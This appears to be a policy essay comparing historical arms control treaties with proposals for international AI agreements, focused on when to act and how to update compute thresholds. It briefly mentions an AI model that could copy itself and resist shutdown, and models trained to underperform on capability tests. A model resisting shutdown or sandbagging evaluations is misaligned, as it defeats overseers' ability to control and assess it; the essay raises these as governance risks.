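Drafters can be more exact about weapons that already exist. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, exempts a weapon if it contains fewer than ten bombs and each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can detect a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Nobody could have written that definition before engineers had built such weapons.

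Knowing how useful a weapon is can also make restraint easier. In 1915 gas looked like a possible way to break the trench stalemate, and Germany feared that France would find it first. The armies fired 66 million gas shells, but gas caused less than 1 per cent of the war's deaths. By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they barely used gas in combat against one another. Treaties banned gas in both wars, but Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was that in the second, governments knew gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome.

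Inspectors also benefit when a weapon is mature. SALT II and START I relied on lists of existing missile types and on records of what each type had done in tests. No such list exists for a weapon nobody has built, and inspectors may not know what to look for.

### The case for acting early

The British scholar David Collingridge described the opposite risk in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

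Submarines followed this pattern. Russia proposed banning them at the Hague conference of 1899, but the delegates, many of whom expected submarines to be useful only for defending coasts, voted the proposal down. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. Britain proposed a ban at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others wanted to keep their submarines and said the problem was how Germany had used them. Governments instead agreed that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them and provide for the safety of their crews. These rules were hard to follow, because a submarine is vulnerable on the surface and has no room for another ship's crew, and all sides abandoned them in the Second World War.

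A simple model makes the trade-off more precise. Suppose the chance that governments know enough to write a good limit after *t* years is 1 − e^(−at), and the chance that they can still get it adopted is e^(−bt). If the two are independent, the chance of success is

(1 − e^(−at)) × e^(−bt)

which is highest at

t = (1/a) × ln(1 + a/b)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the best time to act is after 5.5 years, when governments have a 67 per cent chance of knowing enough and a 38 per cent chance of succeeding overall. If the opportunity disappears five times as fast (*b* = 0.5), they should act after 1.7 years, with only a 29 per cent chance of knowing enough and a 12 per cent chance of succeeding overall. Nobody can measure these rates for a real weapon, but the model shows why waiting for certainty is a mistake whenever the opportunity is shrinking.

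The opportunity shrinks partly because a weapon already in service has people who will defend it. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate, whereas the record for new ones is mixed. Countries that own a weapon also influence how treaties define what is banned. Australia made sure that the cluster munitions treaty would not cover an artillery shell it already had, which releases two anti-tank bombs.

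A weapon can still be banned after it has been deployed. Governments have removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines under the 1997 treaty that bans them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

A deployed weapon also leads to work on its successor. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who studied science policy, examined this problem in "The Military Innovation System and the Qualitative Arms Race", a 1975 essay in the journal *Daedalus*. In a *qualitative* arms race, countries compete over how well their weapons perform rather than how many they have. As the title suggests, Brooks traced this race to the system of laboratories, companies and military staffs that produces new weapons.

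Long development times help explain why such a system is hard to stop. If a weapon takes ten years to develop, its designers have to prepare for the defences a rival might have by then. They judge what is possible partly from their own research, so a country can end up responding to its own engineers' progress rather than its rival's. The United States developed MIRVs partly to overcome a nationwide Soviet missile defence that never appeared. If governments wait for a weapon to stabilise before limiting it, its replacement may already be in development.

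Agreements on numbers can leave this kind of competition untouched. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts that Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Washington and Moscow were arguing over numbers of weapons while accuracy, readiness and speed of delivery kept improving. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, noted that the ceilings agreed at Vladivostok were high enough for both countries to build most of what they had planned. By 1975 missile launchers and MIRVs were familiar enough to count, but governments were still unwilling to set low limits.

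Doty thought the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty had also helped by giving the two powers practice in restraint that each could verify. Scharre and Lamberth also find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. Another drawback of postponing a first, modest agreement is therefore that governments gain this experience later.

### Six limits compared

The table shows six limits on weapons at different stages of development.

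| Limit | State of the technology | Expected military value | Whether it held | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping weapons from balloons (1899) | Balloons hard to steer, no aeroplanes | Unknown | No. It lapsed after five years, and a 1907 renewal failed in 1914 | Aircraft became useful, and major powers stayed out of the renewal |
| Battleships and other large warships (1922) | Mature, except for aircraft carriers | Very high | Yes, for 14 years | Five parties, high costs, and ships that spies could observe |
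| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Rockets and satellites in use, no bombs in orbit | Low compared with missiles on the ground | Yes, with no known breach | Clear rule, few capable states, little to gain |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Weapons in stock, genetic engineering about to begin | Doubtful | For most states, but the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale | Little value to most armies, no inspections |
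| Missile defence (1972) | In service around Moscow, but unreliable | Disputed | Yes, for 30 years | Two parties, large radars that satellites could see |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Close to use on the battlefield | Modest | Yes | Narrow ban that left temporary dazzling legal |

The balloon ban is the best example of a limit that came too early. The American delegate William Crozier argued that the ban should have a time limit, because balloons were still too inaccurate to be useful and governments should reconsider when balloons improved. The ban expired before anyone had a useful bomber. Germany, France and Russia did not accept the 1907 renewal, so Germany was not bound by it when a German airship bombed Liège within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914.

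The Washington treaty is the best evidence for the maturity claim, but it also limited aircraft carriers, which were still experimental. The US Navy commissioned its first, a converted coal ship, the year the treaty was signed. The treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed a small one, the *Ryūjō*, to escape the limit. The London Naval Treaty removed this exemption in 1930. Negotiators had defined the new type of ship badly, but they could correct the definition because they already had an agreement.

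The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also left some cases unclear. From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send its warhead through part of an orbit, and the United States did not treat this as a violation. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

The ban on biological weapons covers any biological agent held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and does not list prohibited organisms. That wording still applied after scientists learned to alter genes. The ban on blinding lasers likewise covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on power or wavelength. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban is more likely to last if it refers to a weapon's intended effect instead of technical details. This approach made the biological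 weapons ban durable, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its secret programme as it joined the treaty and continuing the work into the 1990s.

Four of the six limits held for more than a decade, including the warship limit, the only one that applied mainly to a mature weapon. But even if maturity made no difference, there would be a two-in-three chance that the warship limit would be among the four that held. The six cases therefore cannot show that maturity helps.

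The sample also contains only agreements that governments signed, so it omits the rejected submarine ban and negotiations that never began. Nor can it separate the effect of maturity from that of military value, because the early limits that lasted covered weapons few armies badly wanted. It is hard to know how much the ban on blinding lasers restrains armies if they can legally get a similar effect.

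Most importantly for AI, the table has no early limit on a weapon that governments expected to be decisive. The closest attempt came in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, rejected it.

### Explanations that do not depend on maturity

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that monitoring reveals. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is not cheating may also reveal where its forces are weak or help a rival plan an attack. When no level of access satisfies both countries, they cannot reach a deal, even if both would be better off without an arms race.

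Their mathematical model has one country that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspections, an agreement is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what a cheating country would gain from having the weapon, *k* is the cost of trying to build it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating country can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

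Suppose *G* is 10, *S* is 2, *k* is 0.2 and δ is close to 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other country needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, the other country needs at least a 59 per cent chance of detecting the effort. A technology that engineers understand well is easier to build in secret, so by this calculation maturity can make an agreement harder. Maturity could also make an agreement easier if watchers learn what to look for and τ rises.

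Coe and Vaynman apply the trade-off to three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The limits on large warships avoided this dispute because governments could monitor shipbuilding through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. In the 1990s Iraq had no weapons programme left to hide, but it obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

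This theory fits the cases in the table better than a weapon's maturity does. The warship and missile defence limits covered large objects that outsiders could see, while a biological weapons programme could be hidden in ordinary laboratories. But the theory explains less about the ban on blinding lasers, which seems to have lasted without inspections because armies had little reason to break it.

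Some technologies make the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology will learn a great deal besides what the agreement covers.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
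|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles, with the best prospects for limits | Warships and aircraft, where limits work if inspections are restricted |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology, where limits need intensive inspections that states can often accept | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons, where attempts have nearly always failed |

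Vaynman and Volpe also answer the maturity claim. They argue that uncertainty about a technology's future cannot explain why governments have failed to limit some technologies they understood well, and that agreements can include flexible provisions to deal with uncertainty. The two questions are still partly tied to maturity, since a technology usually spreads to more uses as it develops. Satellites had few uses at the start of the space age. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, that was a better time to agree on limits than later, when much of the economy depended on satellites.

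Other explanations are political. In Cameron's account, the superpowers agreed to the 1963 test ban largely to manage their dispute over Germany. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given up on confrontation after the Cuban missile crisis, and the ban made it much harder for West Germany to build its own bomb. Nuclear weapons had been in service for well over a decade, so their maturity does little to explain why the ban came in 1963. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that lasting agreements have satisfied people with different aims. Supporters of the ABM Treaty could see it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or an advantage over the Soviet Union.

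Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are willing to make a deal. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements with China and Russia are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and they want to change it. The Soviet Union was also hostile to that order, but it signed and largely kept several of the agreements described here. Opposed aims make agreement harder, but on that record they do not rule it out.

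### Maturity and AI

Companies and governments have already deployed AI widely, but it is immature in other ways. The technology is still unstable, since the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year. Its value in war is also uncertain, though Scharre and Lamberth warn that many armed forces already regard it as "game-changing" and may refuse to give it up. Limiting AI is therefore hard both because definitions go out of date, the main difficulty of limiting a technology early, and because many people depend on it, the main difficulty of limiting one late.

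Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. They borrow Schelling's idea of a *focal point*, a line so simple that enemies can observe it without negotiating the details. "No AI" lacks the simplicity that made "no gas" a focal point, because people disagree about what counts as AI and because many military uses are likely to be in areas such as maintenance and data processing. They say such a ban would be like nineteenth-century governments pledging to fight without industry. Those governments did restrict a few products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth expect that limits on particular military uses of AI are possible too.

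Even a narrow limit would be hard to check. A drone that chooses its own targets can look the same as one that a pilot controls. If inspectors found only permitted software on a drone, its owner could still install a different version after they left. In the scheme Vaynman and Volpe use, AI therefore belongs with drones and cyber weapons, which have many uses and whose military use is hard to recognise.

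Governments can partly avoid this problem by limiting something physical, regardless of its purpose. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because outsiders could not tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. A compute threshold works the same way when it applies to a hospital's model as well as an army's. Inspectors then do not have to determine what a model is for, but civilian users bear part of the burden.

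The history of early limits suggests that a threshold on training compute will go out of date, as the 400-gram limit of 1868 did. Developers have already found ways to gain capability without using more training compute, and some future method might make the measure irrelevant. A ban defined by its purpose, such as one on building superintelligence, would last longer, but governments would disagree about which models it covered, and it would not specify what inspectors should measure. The biological weapons ban shows that a durable definition is not enough when a state wants to cheat. An agreement on AI would probably need a stated purpose, a numerical threshold, and a way to change the threshold.

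These are good reasons to expect the first version of an AI limit to be wrong. Whether they justify waiting depends on what might happen in the meantime. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later and rates how difficult each would be to reverse.

| Difficulty of reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new approaches to AI or much greater use of inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of models that can operate without people |
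| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across small sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; a world with more competing powers, or a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

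A new algorithm is almost impossible to reverse because people cannot unlearn it. A trained model is also hard to eliminate, because developers keep many copies during training, spread over different chips and saved at different stages. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove that none remained.

A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown would be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on extreme countermeasures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded.

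Barnett also records which developments could cause others, and this matters as much as the ratings. Eight of the other 14 could lead directly to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, including a refusal of international inspections. A government could reverse that refusal at any time, but a model trained while inspectors were excluded would still exist.

The United States could have removed MIRVs from its missiles, though it would still have known how to build them. START I later let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors have no comparable way to confirm that a government has deleted an AI model.

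The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the paper gives no probabilities or dates. Some are open to dispute. Governments have often struggled to reduce the political influence of a large industry, so it may be optimistic to rate AI companies' influence as "reversible". Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. He concludes that governments should act early, because a clear warning may come too late.

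This argument would have applied equally well ten years ago, and it would still apply if the danger were decades away. Collingridge's dilemma, by contrast, assumes that governments learn by waiting. If waiting brings no useful warning, governments lose the main reason to wait, but they still cannot tell whether they are acting far too soon. The argument is therefore convincing only for measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

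Barnett's recommendations mostly meet that condition, since none of them would ban training. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and fund research on monitoring. They would also make developers report dangerous capabilities and protect employees who raise concerns. The United States and China could begin by exchanging information about their large data centres. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also favours practical steps now to improve the chances of a later agreement.

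The recommendation to keep chip manufacturing concentrated is riskier. Barnett would keep it concentrated through export controls on manufacturing equipment. Scharre and Lamberth also see a use for such controls, but warn that they can backfire by encouraging other countries to build their own industries.

The maturity objection is much weaker against a register of AI chips than against a ban on large training runs. To ban a training run, governments have to decide how much compute is dangerous, and they may get it wrong. A register only requires them to recognise an AI chip, which they can already do, so they could start it before agreeing on which uses of the chips to prohibit.

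## Treaty provisions that let limits change with technology

Negotiators who expect a limit to go out of date can write the treaty to let the limit change without a new agreement. An AI treaty would probably need such a provision. As chips multiply and algorithms improve, no fixed compute limit is likely to keep violations infeasible indefinitely, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

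Some provisions in existing treaties define a ban broadly enough to cover new inventions. Others let the parties change a list or a number by a short procedure. A third kind only commits them to talk when something new appears.

### Bans defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins held without a peaceful purpose, "whatever their origin or method of production". The parties have confirmed at review conferences that the ban covers genetically engineered ones. But an inspector cannot directly observe the purpose for which a microbe or toxin is held. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, arguing that inspections would not catch cheating and would put business and defence secrets at risk.

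The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the same approach. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a quantity suited to that purpose. The treaty therefore lets a water company store chlorine but prohibits an army from dropping it on a town. Investigators could treat chlorine attacks in Syria as chemical warfare even though chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists of particular chemicals.

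One of the permitted purposes is law enforcement, which governments have interpreted differently. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Members argued for years about whether the treaty allowed this, and in 2021 they voted that using such aerosols does not count as law enforcement.

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues also defines its central ban by what a system could do. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to establish how many operations the training used, and the broad definition would still cover methods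 that the numerical limits do not catch.

### Technical annexes and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which chemicals companies must declare and which plants inspectors visit. Amending the main text requires a conference at which no member votes against the change, followed by ratification. Changing a schedule is easier. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full membership decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The change binds every member 180 days after approval, without ratification.

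Members first used this procedure after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. They were not on the schedules, although a Russian chemist had revealed their existence in the early 1990s. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them, and Russia, which denied involvement in the poisoning, proposed additions of its own. Members adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

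Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight. The organisation that enforces the treaty found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The treaty's broad definition still made its use illegal. A list of forbidden AI methods could likewise miss close variants of known methods, so it would probably need a general clause too.

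The new schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. In that time, a fixed compute threshold would loosen about 12-fold if methods improved threefold a year, and about 56-fold if they improved sixfold. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the treaty's distinction between amendments and technical changes, but an AI agreement would have to make technical changes much faster.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

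The first treaty on the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set no limits and mainly committed its parties to research, but the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals then known to damage the ozone layer, by the late 1990s.

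The parties can tighten those cuts through *adjustments*. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

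Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment can change the limits only for chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to an amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which the United States did not ratify until 2022. In an AI agreement, lowering a training threshold would resemble an adjustment, while extending the agreement to inference would resemble adding a chemical.

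The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, and developing countries received money and extra time to comply. Scientists anywhere can measure CFCs in the air, so no government controls the evidence. But the companies that an AI limit would cover hold most of the evidence about how efficient training methods are.

### Standing commissions

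The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with problems under the SALT I agreements. Burr shows that an American draft of July 1971 had proposed such a body to review compliance and verification. The commission had no neutral members, and neither side could be outvoted. In the 1970s it worked out procedures for dismantling old weapons, so the governments did not have to negotiate each detail at a summit.

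The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission could not settle a serious accusation. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that the treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, so that they could not help defend the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

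The commission made its most ambitious attempt to update the treaty in the 1990s. The treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, which both countries wanted, but a good enough defence might also stop long-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how the two countries agreed to distinguish the two kinds of defence. The treaty would not restrict interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The test limits would also apply to faster interceptors, but each country would judge for itself whether those complied with the treaty.

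This rule relied on tests the other side could watch, as SALT II's rule for counting multiple-warhead missiles had. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin recognised that the rule might not last. In a joint statement, published in the Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, they described the technology as still evolving and told the commission to keep consulting. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, five states signed the agreements in September 1997, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the commission after the Soviet Union dissolved. The agreements never took effect because the US Senate did not approve them.

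START I and New START gave their commissions somewhat more freedom by letting them change technical protocols without a treaty amendment, as long as the changes did not affect either party's substantive rights or obligations. Under such a rule, an AI commission could revise how inspectors convert 8-bit operations into 16-bit ones, but could not lower the ceiling on training, which is the main obligation.

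### Agreed Statement D and the quarrel over its meaning

A treaty can also refer to technology that nobody has built yet. In 1971 the American delegation wanted the ABM Treaty to cover future missile defences, such as lasers, that might replace interceptors and radars. Burr reports that the Pentagon's representatives on the delegation thought it unwise to block new technology. The Soviet negotiator Aleksandr Shchukin objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the treaty's subject uncertain.

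Nixon's instructions were a compromise under which neither side would develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Research on fixed land-based lasers could continue, but neither side could deploy them. Nixon also forbade his delegation to discuss future systems in detail, because that might draw Soviet attention to American interest in them.

Agreed Statement D, which supplements the ABM Treaty, covers defences "based on other physical principles" with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If either country created such defences, limits on them would be subject to discussion, according to the text in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. The statement does not mention development or testing.

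That omission became important in October 1985, when the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty. It wanted to develop defences in space under its Strategic Defense Initiative. The treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based systems covered any technology on the traditional reading, but only the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972 on the new, broad reading. Under this reading, lasers were governed only by Statement D, so the United States could develop and test them in space and would have to negotiate only before deploying them.

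The one good argument for the broad reading was that the parties would hardly have needed a separate statement about future systems if the treaty already covered all of them. *Weighing the Evidence*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, added that the text was at best ambiguous and clearly treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones.

The negotiating record supports the traditional reading. In December 1971 the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff suggested describing a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. He pointed out that "currently" kept the definition open to other components, and the word went into the treaty. In January his Soviet counterparts accepted that the treaty's main articles would ban future systems. The traditional reading also gives Statement D a purpose, since it would govern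 the fixed land-based lasers on which research was legal.

The broad reading nevertheless remained official American policy until 1993, when the Clinton administration restored the traditional one. Congress, however, had refused to fund tests that only the broad reading allowed. The 1997 agreements were clearer. They reused the phrase about other physical principles but expressly banned developing, testing or deploying certain space-based components, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (1997).

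Statement D shows how much depends on what is allowed until the parties reach a new agreement. Under its broad reading, a government gained by leaving limits on new technology unsettled. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training methods above 10²² FLOP until its technical body added them to an approved list, which would give developers a reason to disclose a new method and ask for a decision.

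New START's clause on new kinds of weapon was weaker still. A party that thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging could raise the matter in the treaty's commission. Russia showed its Avangard hypersonic glider to American inspectors in 2019, but the glider flew on a type of missile that the treaty already counted. Russia maintained that the treaty did not cover its nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, and the clause did not oblige it to accept limits on them.

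### Short terms and review dates

When a treaty is due to expire, its parties have to decide whether its limits still make sense. When the five-year term of SALT I ended, both governments chose to keep observing its limits. New START also had a fixed term, but no limits remained after it expired in February 2026. An expiry date gives the parties a chance to renegotiate, but it also lets the party that likes the limits least end them by doing nothing.

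Review conferences avoid this risk because the treaty stays in force whatever their outcome. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has never been amended, and its members have adapted it through agreements at reviews every five years. But these agreements need consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document.

Parties can also use reviews to make accusations. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* contains American instructions for a review of the ABM Treaty during the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The delegation was to reject any language suggesting that the treaty was working effectively, or that mutual vulnerability was a workable basis for long-term security. The parties could not have updated the treaty at a meeting where one of them took that position.

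The interval between revisions matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because better methods loosen a fixed ceiling by the factor *g* each year. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, under which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The table compares this interval with others.

| Time before the number changes | Example | Loosening at *g* = 3 | Loosening at *g* = 6 |
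|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Heim and Koessler's suggested pace | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | Waiting period for a Montreal adjustment | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 12 months | Miotti and Wasil's yearly meeting | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| 27 months | Salisbury attack to new chemical schedules | 12-fold | 56-fold |
| 36 months | Review conferences in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 27-fold | 216-fold |

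### Lowering a compute ceiling on a schedule

To avoid negotiating every revision, the parties could write a series of cuts into the agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. If the ceiling starts at *T* and falls by a factor *c* each year, then

permitted effective compute after t years = T × (g/c)^t

The ban stays equally strict only if the ceiling falls each year by the same factor by which methods improve. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the drafters expect methods to improve threefold a year, so they schedule a cut to one third each year. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, the permitted effective compute doubles every year.

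| Years after signing | Ceiling with threefold cuts, in FLOP | Permitted effective compute at *g* = 6 | Ceiling with sixfold cuts, in FLOP | Permitted effective compute at *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

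After three years the ceiling has fallen to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP needed to keep the limit as strict as it was originally. Without a schedule, the ceiling would have been 216 times too high, so even a badly chosen schedule removes most of the error.

The last two columns show the opposite mistake, in which the drafters schedule sixfold cuts but methods improve only threefold. The ceiling is then eight times too strict. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at signing would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, and the agreement would forbid it even though the original limit allowed it.

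These errors are the same size but have different effects. If the ceiling is too strict, the parties lose some useful models until they raise it. If it is too loose, someone may already have trained a dangerous model, and lowering the ceiling will not remove it. This favours lowering the ceiling too fast rather than too slowly. But an overly strict ceiling gives companies a reason to lobby and governments a reason to cheat or leave. Businesses will complain about models they are not allowed to train, while hardly anyone will complain that a limit has become too loose.

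If the parties measured progress after one year, corrected the ceiling to 1.7 × 10²⁵, and made a similar correction every year, the ceiling would never be more than twice as high as it should be. But they would need to distinguish threefold progress from sixfold, and an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, like Epoch AI's, is too wide for that.

No schedule for changing a limit can quickly correct a bad starting number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Those four ban training starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The gap between the lowest and highest thresholds equals more than six years of progress at *g* = 3 and almost four at *g* = 6.

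### Ceilings tied to capability tests

The parties could measure progress instead of forecasting it. When the agreement begins, they would record how well a model trained at the compute ceiling does on a fixed set of tests. Each year a technical body would find the least compute any developer had used to match that score. If it was a sixth of the ceiling, the parties would lower the ceiling to that amount.

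Al Ramiah and colleagues think results on known tasks can help recalibrate a compute threshold, but they do not trust evaluations to trigger a pause on their own, since nobody knows every risk to test for. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body test any model trained legally under it and use the results to propose new thresholds. Restrictions on research, if they worked, would also make it easier to set thresholds. MIRI notes that predictions from training compute might become fairly reliable once methods and data had stopped improving.

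However, a developer could cheat to get a higher ceiling by withholding its best methods from the models it submitted or by training them to do badly on the tests. The tests would also miss a model trained in secret. And people sometimes find ways of prompting an old model that greatly improve its results, which lowering the ceiling for new models does not address.

The parties might also dispute what the results mean. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model which cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one which can is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would start from the evidence that would convince a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial with amateurs, and design tests that approximate it. Miotti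 and Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe. An agreement would have to choose between these standards in advance, because ambiguous evidence would lower the ceiling under Miotti and Wasil's standard but leave it unchanged under Righetti's.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a limit based on the speed of improvement, with no FLOP figure at all. If a company's newest leading model has capability *C*ₙ at time *t*ₙ, its rate of improvement is

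rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

The company crosses the threshold if this rate, measured over at least three months, is at least five times a baseline rate *r*₀. For example, if the baseline is 12 points a year on some index, a gain of 20 points in four months equals 60 points a year and meets the threshold. The three-month minimum prevents false alarms when two releases come close together. If a company releases models more often than that, its new model is compared with one of its own that is at least three months older.

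This rule would detect a sudden jump from a new method that needed little compute. But it applies only after the company has made the jump, and a company could improve at four times the baseline rate for years without triggering it. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so the proposal recommends using the date when training finished, which inspectors would have to verify.

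### Who could change the numbers in the draft AI agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a technical body revise thresholds. An executive council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, to a four-year term and can dismiss them. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus.

| Change | Who makes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
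| Urgent change to training thresholds, cluster size or research limits | Director-General, immediately, for 30 days | Either council member, after 30 days |
| Lasting change to the same limits | Technical body, with the council's approval | Either council member |
| Exemption for an activity considered safe | Technical body | Either council member |
| Amendment to the agreement | Council | Either council member |

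The Director-General may use the urgent power only when inaction would create a security risk. Thirty days is long enough to stop a training run that is about to begin while the two governments examine the evidence. The draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but leaves unclear whether a member could use it before the 30 days end.

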